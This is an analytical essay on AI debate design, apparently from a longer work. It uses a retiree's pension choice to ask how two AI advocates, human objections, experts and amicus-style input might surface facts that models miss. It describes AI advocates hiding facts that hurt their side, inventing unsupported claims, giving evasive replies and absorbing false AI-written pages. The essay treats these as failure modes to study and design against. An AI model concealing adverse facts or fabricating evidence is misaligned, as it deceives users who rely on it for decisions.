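These agents were all trying to help the group find the right answer, whereas an advocate tries to win for its own side. Suppose the retiree's advocates search separately, and only the one defending the lump sum finds the booklet. It leaves out the sentence about health cover because that sentence damages its case, and its opponent can't raise the point without having seen the booklet. If both had read it, the advocate for the monthly payments would have used the sentence. Separate evidence can therefore stop advocates from exposing what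 their opponents leave out, which is what makes debate useful.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, describe the same danger in human groups. If each member argued for only one option, they explain, someone who alone knew of a drawback to their own option would never mention it. They therefore had each member of a three-person group argue for one of three options and swap options every three minutes. These groups mentioned 44 per cent of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38 per cent in free discussion.

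Their decisions were no better, although with 28 groups the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Across both conditions, groups solved only 7 per cent of the problems in which the facts known to every member pointed to the wrong option. They nearly always chose what most members had preferred before talking. Winquist and Larson (1998) had found in *Information pooling* that the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of decisions. Raising such facts can therefore help, but it isn't always enough.

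For two AI advocates, these results support the following order of work:

1. Each advocate writes its own search questions and looks for sources without seeing the other's results.
2. Each lists every relevant fact it has found, with the source, including facts that hurt its side.
3. Software compares the lists and marks what only one advocate found.
4. Both advocates receive both lists and all the sources, and then the debate begins.
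5. The lists stay next to the transcript, so that facts do not disappear in later rounds.

The comparison in the third step matters because an advocate can't know which of its findings are unique. Sharing the sources in the fourth step restores the opponent's ability to catch a concealed fact. In the pension case, the advocate for the lump sum might list the loss of health cover reluctantly or leave it out, but its opponent would have the booklet and a reason to quote it. The same exchange could correct the error about the tax rule if either search found the current law.

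The duty works only as well as it is enforced. Li and colleagues' most effective procedure automatically added the facts to each agent's first message. When they only told GPT-4.1 agents to share everything, accuracy on three tasks was 46.7 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for agents that had all the facts from the start. Software can record which documents an advocate opened, but another reader has to check whether the advocate's list is complete. A third copy of the same model may miss the same sentence the advocate missed.

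Even a complete list may not change the retiree's mind. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people who had formed a preference from partial information hardly ever found the best option, even after reading a discussion that contained all the facts. If she already leans towards the lump sum, she may give the health cover too little weight when she reads about it.

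### When neither advocate looks

Separate search tools do not help if neither advocate thinks to search for health cover. Both start from the retiree's question about which option is worth more, so both are likely to look up interest rates, life expectancy and tax. They may find different pages on these topics, but some of those pages may have copied the same outdated article. If each advocate independently has a 5 per cent chance of checking health cover, the chance that at least one does is still below 10 per cent.

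Giving both advocates the whole booklet at the start avoids this, because they don't have to guess what is in it. But this only works for documents that someone already knows are important. Ji's panel shared one body of evidence and had no way to discover anything outside it. Two advocates with narrow searches are only slightly better off.

Different training might change which questions an advocate raises. An advocate trained on many employers' benefit handbooks might immediately connect pensions with health cover, while one trained on investment guides might not. A model trained mainly on another country's texts could raise concerns that are unusual in the retiree's country, but it could also apply the wrong country's law.

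Training still influences agents that have different evidence. Wan and colleagues gave agents different facts and opposing initial positions, then compared each group's final majority answer with the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The two answers matched in 59 to 76 per cent of cases. On yes-or-no questions, roughly half might match by chance, so the influence was noticeable but far from complete.

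Peter and colleagues found that a specialised climate model helped preserve a broader range of solutions, which offers some support for varied training, but they studied lists of solutions rather than advocates. Ferreira and colleagues varied the models, role instructions and randomness within their teams but did not train any model to complement another. Becker and colleagues used copies of one model in every debate. None of these experiments tested whether an advocate with different training would give a user information its opponent had missed.

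### How distillation can pass on an error

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers, can give separately trained advocates the same mistake. If x is a prompt and y is an answer from the teacher, a common form of this training minimises the average of

−log P(y | x, student)

This average is lowest when the student gives each answer as often as the teacher does. If the teacher states the repealed tax rule in 90 per cent of its answers about lump sums, a student that imitated it perfectly would do the same, whichever company built the student.

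Companies usually mix such text with other material, which weakens the effect but may not remove it. Suppose half of a student's examples about this tax come from the teacher and half from web pages, 20 per cent of which state the repealed rule. A student that reproduced the mixture would state that rule 55 per cent of the time. Its company could therefore choose mostly accurate web pages and still build a model that usually gets the rule wrong.

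A company can remove false statements by checking the teacher's answers against current law. Omissions are harder to catch, because an answer that correctly explains tax, investment returns and inheritance passes this check even if it never mentions health cover. A student trained on thousands of such answers could learn that a good answer on lump sums covers only those three subjects.

It is unknown how much distillation contributes to the errors that today's models share. It could explain the near-identical mistakes of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but a common base model would produce the same pattern. Comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of training on the same web pages. Researchers could test the effect of distillation directly by training four copies of one base model, two on text from the same teacher and two on text from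 a different teacher each, and counting how often each pair missed the same considerations.

AI-written text can also spread an error when a model reads it during a search, without any further training. Becker and colleagues had Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS each write false passages, then showed every model the passages from all three. Accuracy fell by 12 to 55 points in all 27 combinations of writer, reader and test. Models were not consistently more vulnerable to their own writing, though Llama lost some of its usual advantage over the others on its own passages. If the retiree's advocates both find an AI-written page about the repealed tax rule, using models from different companies may give her little protection.

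### Rewarding advocates for what the other missed

Self-play produces two advocates with the same weights. A developer who wanted complementary advocates could instead train two sets of weights and reward each for useful points that its opponent did not raise. If A and B are the sets of considerations the two advocates raise, the first advocate's reward might be

P(A's side wins) + β × |(A \ B) ∩ V|

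Here A \ B contains the points that only the first advocate raised, V contains the points that a checker accepts as true and relevant, and β sets how much each point counts. The second term would give the advocate arguing for the lump sum a reason to disclose the loss of health cover, if the bonus outweighed the harm to its chance of winning. It would also give both advocates a reason to mention an option that neither is defending, such as taking part of the pension in cash.

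Without V, an advocate could earn the bonus by adding irrelevant points to its case. But V makes training depend on the checker's judgment. If the checker is a model that also treats pensions only as a way to get the most money, it may reject the husband's care as irrelevant. Training would then teach both advocates to stop mentioning it, even if their weights were very different.

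## Objections supplied by people

The retiree's daughter can tell both advocates about the husband's illness without anyone training a new model or paying for a second one. People also make arguments that models tend to leave out. In the study by Kim and colleagues, even the pooled essays of five companies' models left out about a quarter of the arguments human writers had made.

A human objection can come from a stored collection of people's writing, an expert who reads the debate, someone the decision affects, or the user. Knowledge differs across these sources, so they can supply different points that the AI advocates miss.

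### How an objection reaches the advocates

The cheapest source is usually a stored collection of people's arguments, such as a newspaper's archive of opinion pieces, the responses to a public consultation, or forum posts by people who have already taken a lump sum. After the advocates' opening arguments, software searches the collection for arguments about the user's question, groups those that make the same point, and removes any that an advocate has already made. Both advocates must then answer the rest, which they receive in the writers' own words.

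Objections collected from people can fill omissions and challenge framings that many people have encountered before. A post by someone whose health cover ended might prompt the retiree to check her own, although it can't tell her what her former employer's plan provides. Collections also go out of date. Kim and colleagues excluded debates whose natural answer changes within about a year, so that differences in how recent the models' knowledge was would not distort the comparison. A collection about pensions can't exclude tax law, even though tax law changes.

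An expert critic reads the transcript, marks false claims, notes missing points, and gives a source for each correction. The advocates reply, and the expert judges whether the reply answers the objection. This is the best remedy for a shared error. A tax adviser would probably notice the repealed tax rule at once. But the adviser won't know about the husband's illness unless somebody mentions it, and, like the advocates, may be used to treating pensions as a question of money.

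The retiree's decision affects her husband and her daughter. Someone asks each of them what they would gain or lose under either option, preferably before they see the transcript, so that its framing doesn't shape their answers. The advocates then receive those answers. This is a good way to break a shared framing, because the husband would bring up his care before investment returns.

Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, combined testimony of this kind with an AI debate in a system that helps residents think about proposed data centres. One model plays both an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, who argue from the same retrieved evidence, which can include residents' public comments. In a trial with 15 people acting as residents, one participant rejected a proposal partly because of testimony about a place's cultural significance to Indigenous people. That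 reason could not have come from the system's county statistics, which covered matters such as water stress.

The user can supply objections too. Software can ask about her circumstances before the debate and let her question either advocate during it, as Rahman and colleagues let their judges do. Both advocates should see every question and answer. Only the retiree knows for certain what she wants the money for, but she can't ask about a rule she has never heard of. In an earlier trial by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues, people with an AI assistant typically asked a factual question, read the explanation and moved on to the next, and they seldom checked a source or compared interpretations. Asking the user a direct question, such as "What will this money have to pay for in the next two years?", may therefore bring out more than giving her an empty box for her own questions.

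| Source | Blind spots it can best fill | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored collection | Omissions and framings that other people have already met | This employer's rules, the husband's illness, recent changes in the law |
| Expert critic | Shared errors and technical omissions | Private facts that nobody has mentioned |
| People affected | Shared framing, family circumstances, local knowledge | Errors they have picked up from the same web pages |
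| User | The purpose of the decision and her own circumstances | Anything she doesn't know to ask about |

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Human groups also assign someone a side when they appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours. Psychologists have compared these appointed critics with people who sincerely disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compares sincere dissent with dissent from a devil's advocate. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two agreed with her that the amount should be low. In some conditions, the third argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had prepared all the arguments in advance, and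 the dissenter's words were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and recorded whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of what she had read.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, apparently this one, the devil's advocate mainly led people to strengthen the view they already held. Participants in that comparison did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, so Nemeth and colleagues tested three versions of the role. The group knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she was arguing, knew that she believed the opposite, or did not know her view. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and a sincere minority did better than all three versions.

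The devil's advocate who believed her own case is the most informative of these. The group knew she was sincere, so the assigned role itself seems to have weakened her influence. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A user who knows that software assigned both advocates their sides may react the same way. But the participants in these experiments thought they were reading other people's views, and a retiree who has not made up her mind has no initial view to reinforce.

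Sincere disagreement also brings out more facts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. As in Stasser and Titus's experiment, most groups had to combine their members' facts to see which candidate was best. Coders watched videotapes of the discussions and noted every fact mentioned.

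| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate | Facts about that candidate mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same weaker candidate | 7% | 46% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best | 26% | 58% |
| Members disagreed, and someone preferred the best | 62% | 77% |

Dissent helped even when every member was wrong, which Stasser and Titus had not found. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and repeated facts more often. But the largest gain came when someone favoured the best candidate. For the retiree, the equivalent would be a person who sincerely thinks she should take a quarter of the pension in cash, an option that neither advocate has been told to defend.

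*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) directly compared genuine disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. The study involved 201 employees and managers in groups of three, some with genuine disagreement and some without, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent members from seeking only information that supported their favourite option, partly because of its effect on the group's confidence.

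### The case for assigned opposition

Assigned opposition can still be useful despite these results. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined earlier experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate only criticises a plan, whereas in dialectical inquiry someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Two AI advocates with opposing answers are closer to dialectical inquiry. Summarising Schwenk's work, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research as showing that both techniques improve group performance compared with relying on an unchallenged expert.

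Assigned criticism can also help when the facts are divided among group members. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, though similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the facts known to everyone point more strongly to the wrong option. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more emotional conflict, which, according to the study, could make a good decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Although an AI advocate has no feelings to hurt, criticism can hurt people's feelings when, for example, a family argues about a pension.

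Most of this evidence compares a devil's advocate with no organised criticism, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a sincere dissenter. Both findings can be true if assigned criticism is better than none and sincere criticism is better still. The two can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that kept putting money into a losing option, and found this tendency weaker in groups whose members really disagreed and which also used a devil's advocate. By the same reasoning, the daughter's objection could add to an AI debate without replacing it.

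### AI critics in human groups

Recent experiments reverse the arrangement by adding an AI critic to a group of people. They test whether the AI can draw out facts that people haven't mentioned, which the retiree's software would also need to do with her family.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three use a text chat to choose among candidates for a university post. Each member saw four ratings of each candidate that the whole group saw and two that nobody else saw. GPT-5 monitored the chat in two-thirds of the groups. After new messages, it scored how much the group might gain from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate's argument for another candidate, and it sent the highest-scoring option if the score exceeded 70 out of 100. GPT-5 was not given the ratings, so it couldn't steer the group to the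 right answer.

All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with AI help and 32.6 per cent of those without. This was true whether the AI addressed the whole group or sent private messages to each member. The AI had a smaller effect on how many private ratings members mentioned. The members of a group held six private ratings of the best candidate between them, and mentioned an average of 1.7 without help, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 when the AI addressed everyone. Only the last was a statistically reliable improvement, and it still left more than 60 per cent of the private ratings unmentioned.

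Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from agreement. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with AI help were more likely to agree. The experiment also tested the summaries, nudges and counterarguments together, so the devil's advocate may not have caused the gain.

More facts do not always change a group's decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 281 groups, with 1,475 people in total, had to choose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o, acting as facilitator, increased the amount of information the groups shared by drawing in the least active members. Neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

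An AI can also pass on a person's objection. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this anonymity to make the juniors feel safer. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and increased satisfaction.

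A junior participant in a related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), found an AI devil's advocate reassuring, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the AI wasn't worth the extra mental effort if the decision would be the same anyway. In the retiree's debate, disguising the daughter's objection as a machine's would also lose the effect that Nemeth and colleagues found, because the reader would no longer know that anyone sincerely held it.

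Several of these experiments counted facts as well as right answers, which was possible only because the researchers had written the full list of facts themselves. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues come closer to measuring coverage in an AI debate. They divided questions about data centres into 27 smaller ones and checked how many each response answered. A model playing a corporate executive answered 85.2 per cent on its own, leaving out evidence that conflicted with the executive's priorities. Exchanges between the executive and a second persona answered 96.3 or 100 per cent, depending on who spoke first. The same model with no persona also answered 100 per cent, so the debate only restored what the executive had left out.

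Their benchmark did not compare coverage with and without the residents' comments, but their trial with people gives a reason to do so. Participants' remarks drew on local, first-hand information 47 times when they used the debating personas, compared with 74 times with a plain map and 71 with a single chatbot. The debate may have distracted people from the testimony, though the sample was small and the system's other features could also explain the difference. None of these experiments counted how many relevant considerations human objections added to a debate between AI advocates.

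### Friends of the court

Courts also rely on two opposed sides, and both sides can leave out something the judges need. One remedy is the amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, a written argument from a person or organisation that is not a party to the case.

At the US Supreme Court, anyone can file an amicus brief through a lawyer admitted to practise there. Since 2023, a filer who meets the deadline has not needed permission from the parties or the Court. Under Rule 37 of the Court's rules, an amicus brief is meant to bring up relevant matter that the parties have not already raised, and one that doesn't is considered a burden on the Court.

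The justices may use an amicus brief, ask about it at the hearing or ignore it, and they usually decline to decide a case on a point that only an amicus has raised. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) was an exception. Dollree Mapp had been convicted of possessing obscene material, and her lawyers mainly attacked the obscenity law. The American Civil Liberties Union's brief included a short request to reconsider whether state courts could use illegally seized evidence. The Court decided the case on that question and barred such evidence. The Court can also appoint a lawyer to defend a ruling that neither party will defend, a form of assigned opposition.

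The amicus system has well-known abuses. Parties' lawyers recruit friendly organisations to file, so briefs that appear independent may follow one side's plan. Filers must disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and name outsiders who paid for it, but they don't have to name the organisation's general funders. Prominent cases attract more than a hundred briefs, many of them repetitive. Nobody cross-examines an amicus about its factual claims as they would a witness, and justices have cited claims that rested on unpublished studies or on research that the filer had paid for.

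An AI debate could use the same test and accept only points that neither advocate has raised. It could also require an answer to each point, which the Court does not do. It would have the same problem of finding out who is behind an objection.

### Shared, false and planted objections

People share blind spots too. Kohli's simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to only four to six independent votes, even with a method that favoured people. People who volunteer an opinion may be even more alike. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI and public debate, note that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and speaking skill, and tend to exclude shift workers and non-native speakers. One participant in the trial by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues suspected that the residents' comments came only from English speakers, and recommended delaying the decision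 until others had been heard. More comments from the same meetings would not have helped. The retiree would likewise learn more from a former colleague, a carer and a tax adviser than from three people in any one of those roles.

Some objections will be wrong, and some will be planted. A company that invests lump sums could fill a pension forum with stories from contented customers. Even an honest collection can overrepresent whoever publishes most. Of the 107 documents that Pačes-Wiles and colleagues collected, 77 were reports and disclosures from six technology companies. There were only 44 public comments. Grouping repeated arguments stops them from gaining weight through repetition. Showing the source also helps, and one participant distrusted a claim after seeing that it came from Google. But people apply this check unevenly. Another participant questioned a claim about jobs because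 of its source, yet accepted the map's statistics because they "felt, like, official".

It is also becoming harder to tell whether a human objection is human. Kim and colleagues note that people now commonly use language models to draft opinion essays and policy memos. If a commenter pastes in an answer from the model behind the advocates, the blind spot returns under a person's name. Suppose n people comment, a of them paste in such an answer, which leaves out health cover, and each of the others has an independent probability p of mentioning it. The chance that anyone does is

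1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵃ

With ten people and p = 0.2, the chance is 89 per cent if all ten write their own comments and 59 per cent if six of them use the model, though the retiree sees ten comments in both cases.

Writing from before chatbots were in general use avoids this problem, and the newspaper essays that Kim and colleagues used are that old. But an old collection about pensions may describe repealed rules. For newer material, it may help to ask people what happened to them rather than what they think, since a model has no experience of losing this employer's health cover. People can still invent experiences, though, or have a model invent them.

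Software that summarizes or groups people's objections can reintroduce the blind spot. Enríquez and colleagues warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views. A model that groups a thousand comments may file a warning about health cover under "financial security", where neither advocate will have to answer it. Users should therefore be able to open a group and read the original comments.

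### Cost, and answers that miss the point

Organised human discussion is expensive, and nobody will arrange it for one pension. Enríquez and colleagues report that a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 people, and that even well-funded deliberative polls are limited to a few hundred, which require trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments to participants.

A single expert is more realistic, and software can reduce the time she needs. To find shared errors, it could list the factual claims that neither advocate has disputed and send her only those. The tax adviser would then read perhaps a dozen sentences, including the repealed rule, instead of three rounds of argument. The list would not reveal omissions, so the software would have to prompt her separately to look for them.

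An advocate may answer an objection fluently without dealing with it. If someone objects that taking a lump sum could end the retiree's health cover, the advocate for the lump sum might reply that health costs are why a large reserve is valuable. The reply is relevant and reasonable, but it doesn't tell her whether she would lose the cover or what a replacement would cost.

Checking that an advocate has engaged with an objection does not solve this, because an advocate can answer an objection with an invented fact. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it found that the persona that spoke second had responded substantively to the first in all 24 exchanges. Yet across all the tests of personas, the corporate executive made 14 of the 20 claims that the evidence did not support. For example, it claimed that data centres use recycled water for cooling, which none of the sources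 mentioned.

A stricter rule would make each advocate state whether it accepts the objection, rejects it or lacks the information to decide, and quote the document it relies on. The third answer is realistic, since the system by Pačes-Wiles and colleagues acknowledged missing evidence in 32 of the 33 cases where they had deliberately withheld it. The person who raised the objection should then decide whether the reply meets it. This is an advantage of asking someone who is available to respond, because the writer of an objection in a stored collection can't judge the reply.

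### Who would have mentioned the health cover

The retiree might have raised the objection herself, but only if she already suspected a connection between her pension and her health plan. A stored collection of objections might have contained a general warning from someone with a different employer. Searching it would have taken almost no effort, but she would still have needed to check the booklet or call the pension office to learn whether the warning applied to her.

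A financial adviser, for an hour's fee, might have asked about health cover as a matter of routine. A tax specialist would more likely have corrected the tax rule and not mentioned health. The person best placed to raise the issue may be a former colleague who took the lump sum and lost the cover. Hearing about it would take a phone call, if the retiree knew whom to call and asked what the colleague regretted instead of which option paid more.

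The daughter has read the booklet and could mention the health cover for free. She could also explain why the family needs cash, but that would mean giving details of her father's illness to the company behind the advocates, or to two companies in a mixed-provider debate. She also has a reason to leave out the sentence about health cover, because she may inherit whatever remains of a lump sum, while the monthly payments stop when her mother dies. The pension office has no such reason, and its staff could confirm the rule in a few minutes.
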